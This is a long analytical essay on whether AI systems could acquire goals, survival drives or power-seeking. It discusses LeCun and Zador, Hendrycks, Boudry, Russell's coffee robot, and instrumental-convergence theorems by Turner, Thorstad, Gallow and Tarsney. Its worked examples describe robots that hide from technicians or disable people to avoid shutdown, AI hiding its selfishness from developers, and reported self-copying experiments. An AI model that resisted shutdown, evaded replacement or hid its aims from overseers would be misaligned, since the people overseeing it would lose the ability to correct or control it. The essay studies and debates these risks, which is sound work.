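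*Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by defining a belief as a representation of how things are and a desire as a representation of a state to be achieved, or a ranking of such states. It acknowledges that a model may give inconsistent answers to different users, which makes it hard to say what the model believes. Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann reply that having beliefs might help a model predict text, so whether it has them is largely a question for research.

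The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because Shanahan's best example depends on a chatbot that hasn't written anything down. If an agent notes "the object is a teapot" in a file and checks the file before each answer, it is committed to the teapot. A medicine robot that writes "fetch the neighbour's tablets at three" in its notes, and acts on them at three, likewise has a plan that outlasts any single piece of text. Shanahan could still say that the robot is playing the part of a burglar. But it would be following a consistent plan in a real house, so calling this "role play" no longer distinguishes it from carrying out an intention unless we also require something like experience.

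### The medicine robot under each criterion

Suppose engineers trained the medicine robot's policy in simulation, copied it into the robot and switched learning off. In the last two rows of the table, the robot instead runs on a language model and keeps written notes.

| Criterion | Verdict on the medicine robot | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback (Rosenblueth and colleagues) | Has a purpose, provided there are tablets to find | Behaviour |
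| Intentional stance (Dennett) | Intends to get the tablets, if assuming so predicts what it does in many situations | Behaviour |
| Original intentionality (Searle) | Has no intentions of its own | Consciousness |
| Selected function (Millikan) | Has states whose function is to fill the cabinet | History of selection |
| Learned reasons (Dretske) | Doubtful, because this robot did not do the learning | History of learning |
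| Reward (Schroeder) | Wants nothing while learning is off | Learning mechanism |
| Felt desire (Strawson) | Wants nothing unless it can feel | Consciousness |
| Integration (Albantakis) | Has no goals of its own if signals only run straight through its network | Internal wiring, which the theory links to consciousness |
| Causal intention (Ward and colleagues) | Intends to take the tablets, but not to leave the neighbour without any | How its choices depend on outcomes |
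| Goal-directedness (MacDermott and colleagues) | Scores high for a full cabinet if its choices reliably lead to one | Behaviour |
| Role play (Shanahan) | Plays a character who intends to get the tablets | Whether anything stable lies behind the role |
| Stored beliefs and goals (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini) | Wants a full cabinet and plans to get the tablets | How its notes guide its behaviour |

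Only Searle and Strawson treat consciousness as decisive, though integrated information theory comes close. The robot has a goal or an intention by most of the tests based on behaviour. Millikan, Dretske and Schroeder look at how the robot's states arose or how they work, and they disagree about a robot that has stopped learning.

None of the criteria requires hunger or any other bodily need. A robot that felt pleased to see a full cabinet would satisfy Strawson's criterion, even if it never needed anything for itself. A defender of the argument about robots could therefore replace "biological desire" with "conscious desire" in premise 2. Premise 3 would then have to be that robots aren't conscious, which is much harder to establish than that they have no bodily needs. And a robot that felt nothing would still go next door when the cabinet was empty and stay at home when someone had filled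 it.

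## Would a machine that never evolved want power or survival?

Many researchers accept that machines can pursue goals, but think that only evolved creatures want power or survival. Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued this in Scientific American in 2019. A robot with the goal of keeping a medicine cabinet full might take the neighbour's tablets, but it wouldn't necessarily want to control the street or avoid being switched off.

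LeCun and Zador treat intelligence as a means of reaching goals, which have to come from somewhere else. Animals' goals come from natural selection, because animals that tried to stay alive left more offspring. Our ancestors used intelligence to gain status, and status helped them reproduce, so we tend to assume that anything clever will want to be in charge. LeCun and Zador conclude that AI systems, which have no such history, have no survival instinct and will serve whatever goals people give them.

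LeCun and Zador suggest that the difference between intelligence and the urge to dominate would seem more obvious if we had evolved from elephants or orangutans. Female Asian elephants live in close, cooperative groups with no clear hierarchy. The males often fight for dominance, because only the strongest get to mate. Orangutans live mostly alone, and only the males sometimes fight over mates. LeCun and Zador infer that the urge to dominate has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence.

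The elephants are good evidence that a clever animal need not want to dominate, though the link between testosterone and aggression in people is weak. But they are no evidence that it need not want to survive, since a female elephant with no interest in rank still runs from danger. This also counts against the article's subtitle, which traces the impulse to dominate to the survival instinct.

The psychologist Steven Pinker had made much the same argument in *Enlightenment Now* in 2018. He thinks that people who fear a robot takeover confuse intelligence with wanting something. Humans have both intelligence and ambition because they evolved through competition, and he sees no law that forces the two together. He jokes that women are an advanced intelligence without the urge to conquer. Like the elephant example, this doesn't show that intelligence can exist without a desire to survive, since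 women also want to stay alive.

None of this supports premise 2, the claim that motives come from biological desire. LeCun and Zador accept that an AI system can pursue a goal people set for it, and they expect people to use AI as a weapon. The medicine robot could take the tablets without any interest in power or its own future.

### Does the conclusion follow?

On his website, TurnTrout, the AI researcher Alex Turner points out a logical gap in the article. Even if evolution produces a survival instinct, it doesn't follow that something that never evolved lacks one, just as a burst pipe can make a street wet when it hasn't rained. Logicians call the mistake of assuming otherwise denying the antecedent.

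The argument is more reasonable as a claim about evidence. Every survival instinct we know of came from evolution, so we have no reason to expect one without it. The strength of this evidence depends on how common other sources of such an instinct are. AI systems might come under natural selection, training might produce something similar, or a system might copy the wish to survive from human writing. A machine might also protect itself just because it can't finish its task if someone switches it off, as Stuart Russell argued against LeCun in 2019.

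Turner grants that LeCun and Zador are right to ask why an objective chosen by people would have to encourage an AI to seek power. He thinks the debate should have been about how likely it is, given the objectives people might choose, that seeking power is the best strategy or that a system would learn to do it. Turner now also warns against treating a reward as the system's goal. Even people who choose the reward carefully don't fully determine what the system will pursue.

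### Natural selection among AI systems

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks (2023) argues that evolution could shape AI too. He relies on the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: members of a population must differ, the differences must affect how well they survive and reproduce, and offspring must inherit those differences. These conditions don't require DNA. AI models differ, and people use some more than others. In *Introduction to ML Safety*, Hendrycks (2024) lists three ways a model's features can be inherited: people copy the model, they modify it, or another AI learns to imitate it.

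Natural selection often produces selfish creatures, and Hendrycks expects it to produce selfish AI systems. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) defines selfish traits as those that expand AIs' influence at the expense of humans. An AI can have such traits without being greedy or cruel. For example, an AI that helps engineers build cleverer systems that nobody understands would count, because people lose some control. Hendrycks thinks competition will drive this process, since companies and governments will adopt the most effective agents to beat their rivals. He predicts that such agents will tend to be "deceptive, power-seeking, and follow weak moral constraints" (quoted in Boudry and Friederich, *The Selfish Machine?*).

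Marginal Revolution's *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* (2023) objected that Hendrycks had no formal model, although evolutionary biology and economics are full of them. Even a very simple model helps to show what the dispute is about. Suppose that 1% of household robots hide when a technician comes to replace them. If nobody notices, these robots stay in use longer, and the manufacturer makes 1.1 copies of their design for every copy of the ordinary one. If the owner notices, the robot goes to the scrapyard and nobody copies it. If q is the chance that the owner notices, the relative success of hiding in each generation is

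1.1 × (1 − q).

If owners never notice, robots that hide grow from 1% of the total to 54% in fifty generations. If owners notice 20% of the time, robots that hide are copied only 0.88 times as often as the others, and after fifty generations fewer than one robot in 50,000 hides. Hiding spreads only if owners notice less than about 9% of the time. Lewontin's conditions hold in both cases, so we can't use them to predict whether selection will make robots more selfish or less.

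### Wild animals and domestic ones

The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich make a similar point by comparing AI development to domestication. Dog breeders kill dogs that attack people, or refuse to breed from them. This process meets all of Lewontin's conditions, and it has made many breeds gentle. Similarly, GPT-5 exists because people decided what to build and release, not because GPT-4 released slightly different copies of itself to compete in the wild.

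Boudry and Friederich accuse Hendrycks of switching between two meanings of natural selection. He uses a broad definition, which includes breeding, to show that AI systems evolve. He then predicts that they will be selfish, which we would expect if nobody controlled their breeding. But domesticated AI systems could still be dangerous. People have bred dogs to fight, and an army could select AI systems for how well they kill.

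The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith argues that a process can be more or less Darwinian in several respects, such as how accurately things are copied and whether success depends on an individual's own features. Boudry and Friederich use his framework and focus on where changes come from and who selects among them. The table applies these dimensions to AI.

| Dimension | Strongly Darwinian process | AI development so far |
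|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of copying | High but imperfect, with at most about one lasting error per ten billion DNA letters in each generation | Almost perfect, so copying errors matter little |
| Source of differences | Random mutation and the mixing of genes | Mostly training and engineers' deliberate changes |
| Effect of small changes | Usually a small change in success, so a population can improve step by step | Less important, because engineers can jump to a new design |
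| Specialised reproduction | Only certain cells, such as eggs and sperm, produce offspring | Loosely similar, since companies copy a stored model and not each robot that runs it |
| Reason for success | The individual's own features | Mixed, since price and marketing also matter |
| Inheritance | From one or two parents | From many sources, including rivals' published work |
| Selection | Nobody chooses | Developers, buyers and regulators choose |

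Boudry and Friederich think the last row matters most. Even if every difference between robots arose at random, buyers who wanted obedient robots could still make obedience more common.

Competition between companies doesn't have to change this. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer, partly because passengers avoid airlines with a bad record. Security failures that came to light after the Lockerbie bombing in 1988 contributed to Pan Am's bankruptcy. But a plane crash is hard to hide, while an AI's tendency to resist control might not show up for years. Boudry and Friederich accept that AI is harder to regulate because it has so many uses and its workings are obscure. They answer that breeders managed for centuries without understanding genes, though some of the potatoes they bred were poisonous.

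An AI system might also work out what its developers were looking for and hide its selfishness from them. Boudry and Friederich reply that this is close to circular, because a system would already have to be selfish to want to hide its selfishness. They are right that something else must explain how the selfishness began. But if it came from training or imitation, developers who removed every system that looked selfish would keep the ones that hid it best.

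### Could AI go feral?

The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels are more worried. In *Evolvable AI*, a 2026 paper in the journal PNAS, they argue that current trends may soon produce AI systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can all evolve. Like Boudry and Friederich, they distinguish between "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the standards and control reproduction, and "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises without human control.

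In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry discusses Tierra, a digital world where small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time. Nobody picks the winners, and the programs have evolved into parasites and even parasites of parasites. So software can evolve behaviour that helps it survive, even if nobody asked for that behaviour and the software is not intelligent in any ordinary sense. LeCun and Zador's premise that AI did not evolve therefore describes only how people have built AI so far, which could change.

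The other example, the Darwin Gödel Machine, uses a language model to rewrite a coding agent and then tests the new version. Müller and his co-authors think it is "edging closer" to an ecosystem. Boudry argues that people still choose the coding tests that largely determine which agents reproduce, and he seems to be right about this system.

The sharpest disagreement is about whether selecting AI systems for intelligence makes them harder to control. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry argue that farmers select animals for traits like tastier milk, which don't make the animals harder to control. People will select AI systems for intelligence, they argue, and humans control other species because we are more intelligent. Boudry replies that chess programs now play far better than any grandmaster and are no harder to control. This is a weak comparison, since a chess program can only choose chess moves,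 while an AI agent might be able to send messages, write software or spend money.

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry also note that anyone can copy and modify an openly released model, which makes AI development look less like farming and more like ecology. Boudry answers that having thousands of breeders is normal, as with dogs, and that breeders who want different things are less likely to produce one selfish type. This answer assumes that people still do the copying.

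Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting, or made unauthorised copies by exploiting weaknesses in their host computers. They accept that evolution didn't produce this behaviour, but say it could make uncontrolled evolution possible. They also argue that breeders can judge complex AI systems only by their outward behaviour, so tests may miss a rare but catastrophic failure. In the example of the robots that hide, q would then be low.

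Boudry agrees that self-replicating agents should not be released. If some escaped, attempts to delete them would favour whichever were hardest to delete, much as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. He expects a long arms race like the one with computer viruses, not the end of humanity. Living things don't always stay domesticated either, and *Getting Back to Nature* reviews how domesticated animals and plants have gone feral.

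### Training as a source of persistence

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *How could a machine end up with its own priorities?*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that training can make an AI driven even if it never competed in the wild. An AI might find a drug for Alzheimer's disease without much initiative, but they think a cure for ageing would require one that plans, runs experiments and keeps going when it meets an obstacle. Companies want AI that can solve such problems, so they will train for persistence whether they mean to or not.

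Suppose that during training, each of the medicine robot's attempts to get tablets has a 50% chance of failing because a shop is shut or a shelf is empty. A robot that gives up after one attempt fills the cabinet half the time. One that makes up to four attempts fills it about 94% of the time (1 − 0.5⁴). If the score depends only on whether the cabinet is full, training will strengthen whatever made the robot keep trying.

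Yudkowsky and Soares don't think the robot would need to feel determined. They also argue that a drive can be useful without exactly matching what selection favours. Early humans who wanted hot meals had more descendants, even though they wanted the meals for their own sake. Much later, people with the same kinds of desires invented birth control. Similarly, training might give an AI goals that earn high scores at first but lead it to behave differently once it becomes more capable.

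This argument is fairly convincing about persistence at a task, but persistence isn't the same as wanting to survive. If nobody tried to switch the robot off during training, it was never directly rewarded for preventing a shutdown. But it did learn to get around locked doors and empty shelves, and it might treat a person reaching for the switch as another obstacle. Or it might have learned to stop when people ask. We can't tell from this argument which is more likely.

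Computational Complexity's *Computers Don't Want* (2025) raises a more basic doubt about the book. It accepts that a crafty AI determined to destroy humanity could succeed, but questions whether we should reason about AI as if it had preferences. On Dennett's view, that depends on whether it helps us predict the AI's behavior.

### Drexler's case for AI that works when asked

In *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything* (2025), Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, thinks training usually produces something less driven than evolution does. He points out that an animal must stay alive to pass on its genes, so selection for survival has shaped every part of it. In training, only a model's performance on tasks matters, not whether the model lasts. Even a version that performs badly provides information for the next adjustment, whereas an animal that dies before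 reproducing passes on no genes.

An AI system may not even be a single thing that could want to survive. A modern system may use dozens of models for a moment each, and a fleet of robots may share what each one learns. Drexler says current systems have "responsive agency", meaning they apply their intelligence when someone gives them a task or a role. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* illustrates his earlier work with an imaginary version of Google Translate that is better than any human translator but is still just a translation app.

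Drexler thinks very large projects could work the same way. Some models would propose plans, people would choose among them, other models would carry out limited tasks, and still others would check the results. No single system would need a lasting goal of its own.

But a system that responds to a request can still have a lasting goal. If someone asks the medicine robot to keep the cabinet stocked, that one request gives it a goal for years, as long as nobody withdraws the instruction. The robot doesn't need a private wish to stock cabinets. Boudry writes in *What Does AI Want?* that AI systems will sit there forever if nobody asks them for anything. Even if that is true, people do ask them for things, and those requests can give them lasting goals.

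Drexler also allows for exceptions. Language models can imitate people's wish to live and gain power when the context calls for it. Reinforcement learning, certain designs or economic pressure could also lead a system to protect itself. He calls this "contingent agency" because it depends on choices that people could make differently. This brings him closer to Yudkowsky and Soares than his title suggests, since they think companies will keep making the choices that lead to it. Drexler worries most about systems that do what people selected them for, such as social media algorithms that hold our attention and leave us addicted and divided.

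Boudry uses Drexler's essay to argue that language models only appear to deceive. He says real deception must benefit the deceiver, as a moth's false markings help its genes to spread, and that a language model has nothing comparable at stake once people are using it. But he also says that AI companies retrain models that deceive and select against deception in later releases. If so, a model that deceives undetected is more likely to pass on its features, which looks like the kind of stake he says is missing.

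### What would count against each view

Suppose the medicine robot hides when a technician comes to replace it. This would surprise LeCun and Zador, but Drexler could say that it was imitating robots in stories, and Yudkowsky and Soares could say that it had learned to get around obstacles. To test these explanations, researchers could train only one of two copies of a language model on long, difficult tasks. If that copy resisted being switched off much more often than the other, imitation alone would be a poor explanation, because both copies were trained on the same stories. If AI agents learned to do months of difficult work and still stopped as readily as a chatbot does, that would be evidence against Yudkowsky and Soares's view.

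Drexler expects self-protection to depend on context and training, so it should mostly disappear when developers change them. A system that kept protecting itself in many different roles, even after developers had trained it to stop, would be evidence against him. Boudry's view is harder to test because he thinks a real drive to survive must be programmed in or come from thousands of generations of blind selection. He could therefore dismiss almost any self-protection in today's systems as mere appearance. Even without a real drive, the behavior can still cause practical problems, as with the technician who couldn't find the robot.

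Hendrycks predicts that selfish traits will spread from one generation of AI to the next as companies compete. Boudry cites a claim that newer models do better on tests of alignment, which measure how well they behave as people intend. That is evidence against Hendrycks's prediction, though it is weaker if models can learn to hide what the tests look for. Rana and Singh (2026) address the danger of AI going feral in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*. They call for measurable thresholds to show when a system can evolve enough to need special controls. An obvious measure would be how often AI agents copy themselves without permission, and whether those copies make more copies.

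## Can harm follow from a goal that has nothing to do with survival?

A machine might harm someone without wanting power or caring about its own survival, just because the person got in the way of its task. AI researchers argued about this in 2019, after LeCun shared his and Zador's article on Facebook. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces the exchange.

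One commenter, Elliot Olds, objected that an AI whose goal was to make as much money as possible on the stock market would resist being shut down, because a shutdown would interfere with that goal. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, gave a simpler example. A robot gets a reward only for fetching coffee. There is some chance, however small, that a person nearby will switch it off, and the robot has a button that switches off the person. Russell said the best plan for getting the coffee must include pressing the button, even though nobody gave the robot hatred, a desire for power or a survival instinct.

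Yoshua Bengio, who had recently shared computing's Turing Award with LeCun and Geoffrey Hinton, asked LeCun for his response. LeCun gave five:

1. Once the robot has delivered the coffee, it has no more reason to protect itself, and you can turn it off.
2. Only someone unbelievably stupid would give a very powerful machine an open-ended objective without any safeguards.
3. Designers could add new terms to the objective when they noticed bad behaviour, much as education and laws shape what people want.
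4. Even a very intelligent machine is physically vulnerable. A virus is far less intelligent than a person but can still kill one.
5. A second machine built only to stop the first would always win if it had similar computing power, because specialised machines beat general ones.

The dispute is mostly about safeguards. Physical attacks and guard machines might stop the robot, but that doesn't show it lacks a reason to press the button. LeCun is right that the reason disappears once the coffee arrives, but the robot may already have pressed the button by then. The medicine robot's task, moreover, has no end, since a cabinet that is full today may be empty next week.

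### How big must the safeguard be?

Suppose delivering the coffee is worth 1 to the robot, and the person will switch it off with probability p before it delivers. If the robot leaves the person alone, its expected value is 1 − p. If it disables the person, it is sure to deliver the coffee, but its designers may have built in a penalty c for disabling people, which reduces the value to 1 − c. The robot therefore disables the person whenever p is greater than c.

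| Chance of being switched off (p) | Penalty (c) | Value of leaving the person alone | Value of disabling the person | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0 | 0.99 | 1.00 | Disables the person |
| 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.99 | 0.95 | Leaves the person alone |
| 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.95 | Disables the person |

Russell is right that the robot doesn't need a survival instinct. In the calculation, staying on has value only as a way to deliver the coffee. If a second robot were certain to bring the coffee anyway, the first would gain nothing by pressing the button.

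LeCun is right that a simple safeguard can work. A penalty of 0.05 is enough when the chance of a switch-off is 1%, but not when it is 10%. That is a problem because people are most likely to use the switch when a robot is already misbehaving. A penalty above 1 would always be enough when the task is fetching coffee, but more valuable tasks need larger penalties. Suppose the medicine robot gets a reward of 1 for each day that the cabinet is full and expects to work for another 1,000 days. A 1% chance that its owner will switch it off for good today lowers its expected reward by 0.01 × 1,000 = 10, so a penalty of 1 would not stop it.

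Zador raised a different objection. He argued that killing people is unlikely to be the robot's best plan. Unless the robot is all-powerful, people might retaliate or build protector robots at least as well armed. If it is all-powerful, it has countless other ways to keep itself switched on, such as putting an impenetrable force field around the off switch. He compared killing to solving X + Y = 4 with 642 and −638, which is correct but not the natural answer.

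If disabling the person has a probability r of provoking retaliation that stops the robot from getting the coffee, doing so is worth 1 − r − c, where c is the penalty. The robot therefore disables the person only when p, the probability of being switched off, is greater than r + c. With a 1% chance of a switch-off and a 20% chance of such retaliation, it leaves the person alone even without a penalty.

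Russell replied that he had described the best plan in the example as he defined it, and that researchers also want to avoid a robot that nobody can ever switch off. Zador's force field helps Russell's case, because it assumes that the robot has a reason to guard its switch. Violence may often be a poor way to do that, but the medicine robot could instead hide in the garage when its owner came to switch it off. Hiding would carry little risk of retaliation and would not trigger a penalty for injuring people.

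### Would anyone leave out the brakes?

LeCun compared Russell's robot to a car without brakes, which would kill people, and asked why anyone would build one. Francesca Rossi, another AI researcher, similarly asked why people would build a machine that could kill and not give it guidelines that put a human life above a cup of coffee.

Russell answered that people give machines the wrong objectives all the time, citing social media systems that maximise clicks. LeCun pointed out that Facebook, where he worked, had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier. Russell thought this proved his point, since Facebook had stopped because the objective was wrong, and its platform reached billions of people. LeCun saw it as an ordinary case of engineers noticing a bad effect and correcting it. He expected machines to be much easier to correct than people, because engineers can change a machine's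 objective directly.

LeCun also claimed that a threat to humanity's existence would have to be designed explicitly. Russell offered climate change as a counterexample. Nobody created corporations to warm the planet, but fossil-fuel companies pursued profit and, in his view, outwitted everyone who tried to stop them. The people who run these companies have ordinary human motives, so the example is not evidence about machines without drives, but it does show that a goal can lead to enormous harm that nobody wanted.

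Bengio summed up the disagreement as a question about "value misalignment", the gap between the objective people give a machine and what they really want. He suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of closing the gap, while Russell would not accept the remaining 0.1% risk if human survival was at stake. Bengio was unsure that people could close it, but thought it reasonable to expect that they would. He also worried that one greedy person might release a dangerous AI even if everyone else knew how to build a safe one, a risk the others had hardly discussed.

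### Omohundro and Bostrom

Russell's robot has one particular goal, but Stephen Omohundro in 2008 and the philosopher Nick Bostrom in 2012 made a much more general claim, which Bostrom called instrumental convergence. They argued that an intelligent machine, whatever its final goal, will probably also aim to stay in operation, keep its goals from changing, improve its own thinking and acquire resources, because these help with almost any goal. Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* discusses Bostrom's example of a machine whose only goal is to calculate the digits of pi. Such a machine would have a reason to acquire unlimited resources and remove possible threats, and human beings might be both resources and threats.

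*A mind needn't be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity* explains how a machine might protect itself without fearing death. People avoid oncoming trucks partly by instinct. A machine sent to fetch coffee might instead work out that it can't do so if a truck hits it, and reject any plan that involves walking in front of one. If this were its only reason for avoiding trucks, it would let one hit it whenever that got the coffee delivered sooner.

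Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* objects to Omohundro's suggestion that even a chess program might seek more computing power or harm people to win. It argues that the program's goal has no meaning outside the game. Like Boudry's comparison with chess programs, this argument is reassuring only about machines with very few options. The essay accepts that people who taught chess to a military drone that could identify and kill combatants should not be surprised if it killed its opponent. The medicine robot also has more options than a chess program, since it can go through the neighbour's back door.

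### Counting the goals that favour staying on

Some researchers have tried to prove a version of Bostrom's claim. Alex Turner, who criticised the logic of LeCun and Zador's article, made the best-known attempt with Smith and other colleagues in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019). They examine which choices would be best for most of the goals an agent might have.

Suppose the medicine robot stays off for good if its owner switches it off. If it stays on, it can choose to end up permanently in the kitchen, the garage or the garden. We have no idea what it values, so we give each of the four outcomes a random value, drawn independently from the same distribution. Each outcome is then equally likely to have the highest value, so there is a three in four chance that the robot has to stay on to get what it values most.

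The argument doesn't depend on random draws. Any four different values, such as 10, 6, 3 and 1, can be assigned to the four outcomes in 24 ways. Being off gets the 10 in 6 of these, and an outcome that requires staying on gets it in the other 18. Turner and colleagues prove a general version. Roughly, if one choice leads to a set of lasting outcomes that contains a copy of the set another choice leads to, then at least as many rearrangements of the values favour the first choice as favour the second.

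"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" defines an agent's power as its average ability to achieve a wide range of goals. If the value of each state is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, an agent stuck in a single state has a power of 1/2, the average value of that state. An agent that can choose between two lasting states has a power of 2/3, because it can pick the better one. In the video game Pac-Man, a dead player is stuck on the "game over" screen, while a living one can reach thousands of other lasting states. Staying alive is therefore the better choice for most possible goals, even though most of them have nothing to do with scoring points.

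The theorem covers agents that always make the best choice in a world with a finite number of states, all of which they can observe. The result about shutdown also assumes that the agent maximizes only its average reward over the very long run. Turner and colleagues conjecture, but don't prove, that agents that give almost as much weight to the distant future would gather resources at the expense of others. They also acknowledge that designers try to choose good goals, so a real machine's goal would not be random.

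### Thorstad's three claims

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that people who fear an AI takeover often conflate three claims. The first is that certain things, such as power, would help an agent achieve its goals. The second is that the agent is likely to pursue those things. The third, and most extreme, is that it is likely to pursue them so far that, if it succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future.

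Thorstad gives himself as an example. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Very few people try to rule the world, and most wouldn't enjoy it. To predict an AI takeover, we would need to show that an AI would care so little about anything else that it would accept the loss of humanity's future to gain power.

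Thorstad also attacks the counting argument itself. He imagines replacing the single "off" state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states in which an agent only does things like count different numbers of sheep. The agent can move freely around Dreamland but can never leave. Suppose Dreamland has nine states and the medicine robot still has three outcomes if it stays on. Nine of the twelve possible outcomes are then in Dreamland, so if we assign values at random as before, three-quarters of possible goals favour going there.

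This result implies that designers can make AI safe by adding more sheep. Thorstad thinks it more plausible that a sophisticated agent would see that all the states in Dreamland are much the same and value them about equally. But then we can't predict what it will do by counting states, as the argument that it would avoid shutdown did. This is a serious problem for the claim that most goals favour staying on. It doesn't affect the coffee robot example, though, because we know that robot's goal and can calculate what it will do without counting states.

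Thorstad's other objection is that counting the ways to rearrange an agent's values doesn't show how likely each one is. Suppose he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers would make him a robber, but this doesn't mean he could easily have become one. Adding blackmail and murder to his options increases the share of rearrangements that favour a crime, but doesn't make him any more likely to commit one. The same applies to a machine, because its goals come from training, which doesn't shuffle values at random.

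How much this reassures us depends on how well training works. In *Human Compatible*, Russell imagined a very powerful AI whose task is to cure cancer as quickly as possible. It gives everyone tumours so that it can test millions of drugs at once. Thorstad asked GPT-4o whether it would do this, and it refused, saying that the aim was to save lives and end suffering. He takes this as a sign that language models understand instructions too well to pursue them so literally. But the test was a single question about an imaginary situation. It shows that the model could give the right answer, but not necessarily that it would act on that answer if it had a laboratory and doing so made its task harder.

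### What random desires would favour

Gallow calls his hypothetical superintelligent machine Sia and accepts, for the sake of argument, that we should treat her desires as random. He points out that something can be useful to have but not worth pursuing. Being a billionaire would help him achieve his own goals, but he won't try to become one because he values the time it would take more than the money. Similarly, if Sia's only goal is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible, improving her own mind or hoarding resources would just keep you waiting.

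Gallow proves that, in a single decision, random desires are equally likely to favour either of two actions. If the medicine robot had to choose between being off and being on, with no further choices, the odds would be even. Staying on did better in the example with the kitchen, garage and garden only because it let the robot choose among three outcomes.

Gallow finds that Sia would be biased towards leaving less to chance, keeping her desires as they are and having more choices later. Suppose she has to decide whether to let someone change her desires. If she keeps them, she will be able to choose between two prizes. If she lets them be changed, she will certainly take the first prize. This gives three possible outcomes: keeping her desires and getting either prize, or changing them and getting the first. If the values of these outcomes are independent and come from the same distribution,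 there is a two-in-three chance that the best outcome is one in which she keeps her desires.

*A timing problem for instrumental convergence* denies that rational agents tend to preserve their goals. The argument is roughly that an agent can't fail at a goal it has given up. If the medicine robot lets its owner turn it into a vacuum cleaner, it may neglect the cabinet afterwards, but it will no longer have the goal of keeping the cabinet full. This seems right about the robot after the change. But before the change, the robot still has that goal and may be able to predict that the cabinet will end up empty, which seems like a reason to resist.

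The bias towards later choices that Gallow describes differs from a wish to survive. In his example, Sia can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of dying. If she survives, she gets the same choice again. Because the dangerous option leads to more choices, random desires will usually favour pulling the trigger. The bias also doesn't clearly favour getting rid of people, because dealing with them gives an agent more decisions to make.

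Gallow also warns against confusing "more likely" with "likely". Someone asked to pick a number between one and a billion is more likely to pick 500,000,000 than 456,034, because people like round numbers, but is very unlikely to pick either. Similarly, Sia might be slightly more likely to exterminate humanity than to devote herself to gardening, without being at all likely to do it. Gallow says that anyone who objects to his argument should object to how it assigns probabilities to desires. This is also the part furthest from practice, since engineers train a machine for particular tasks rather than choosing its desires at random. But if a machine's desires are not random, we have to find out what they are before we can say whether it is safe.

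### Replies to the objections

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), the philosopher Christian Tarsney partly defends Bostrom's claim against Gallow and against *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), an earlier version of Thorstad's argument. Tarsney says that an agent has more power if it can bring about a wider range of results, where a result may be a set of probabilities rather than a certain outcome. If one situation lets an agent do everything that another does and more, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose the first. If the situation improves the agent's abilities in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose it and will take at least a small risk to reach it.

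Survival roughly fits this description. A surviving machine can still do nothing if that turns out to be best, and doing nothing is all that a destroyed machine can do. Survival therefore usually gives it every option that destruction would, plus others. Information fits too, since an agent that learns something without giving anything up can always ignore it.

But real choices nearly always involve giving something up, and then it matters which options the agent gains. Suppose one path leads to outcomes A, B and C with probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. A second path lets the agent choose between two sets of probabilities, either 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6 or 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. The second path offers more choice, but C is equally likely whatever the agent does, so the agent should take the first path if it prefers A to B and the second if it prefers B to A. If its goals are random, either preference is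 equally likely, so the extra choice doesn't make the agent more likely to take the second path.

Tarsney concludes that knowing power is useful often doesn't let us predict what an agent will do, because we can't rank its options by power without knowing its goals. He thinks the prediction works better for an agent with a good chance of getting absolute or nearly absolute power, because an agent that can bring about anything doesn't have to give up one option for another. The argument is therefore strongest for extremely powerful machines, about which we have the least evidence. Tarsney doesn't defend the whole case for an AI catastrophe and is unsure how much weight to give it.

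Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne reply differently to critics who say that an AI might want some power without wanting to destroy anyone, just as countries compete for power without always trying to wipe each other out. They sympathise with this view, but note that countries hold back partly because of what their rivals could do to them, and a vastly more powerful AI might have nothing to fear from us.

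Cappelen and colleagues also suggest considering the conditions in which AI systems might exist. If people constantly destroyed and replaced them, took the products of their work and frustrated most of their goals, even a moderate interest in self-preservation would be more likely to lead to catastrophe. In the coffee example, these conditions would raise p. The reply strengthens the argument by adding assumptions about the world to Bostrom's general claim. They treat it as one consideration that makes safe AI a few percentage points less likely.

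### Hinton and Mitchell

Geoffrey Hinton agrees with Russell. He told Quanta Magazine that any sufficiently intelligent agent that can set its own subgoals will realise it has to survive to achieve the goals we gave it, even if nobody tells it to survive. This conflicts with Di Paolo's view that survival has to come before any other goal.

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, replied that people don't behave like this. Someone asked to get a cup of coffee doesn't start gathering all the resources in the world and making sure nobody can stop them. She thinks the single-minded machine is modelled on the large corporation, and cites the science fiction writer Ted Chiang, who argued that corporations are what really pursue one goal regardless of the consequences. Mitchell also thinks we worry about chatbots because they use language. Nobody worries that Sora, a video-making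 program, will try to avoid a shutdown so that it can finish a clip.

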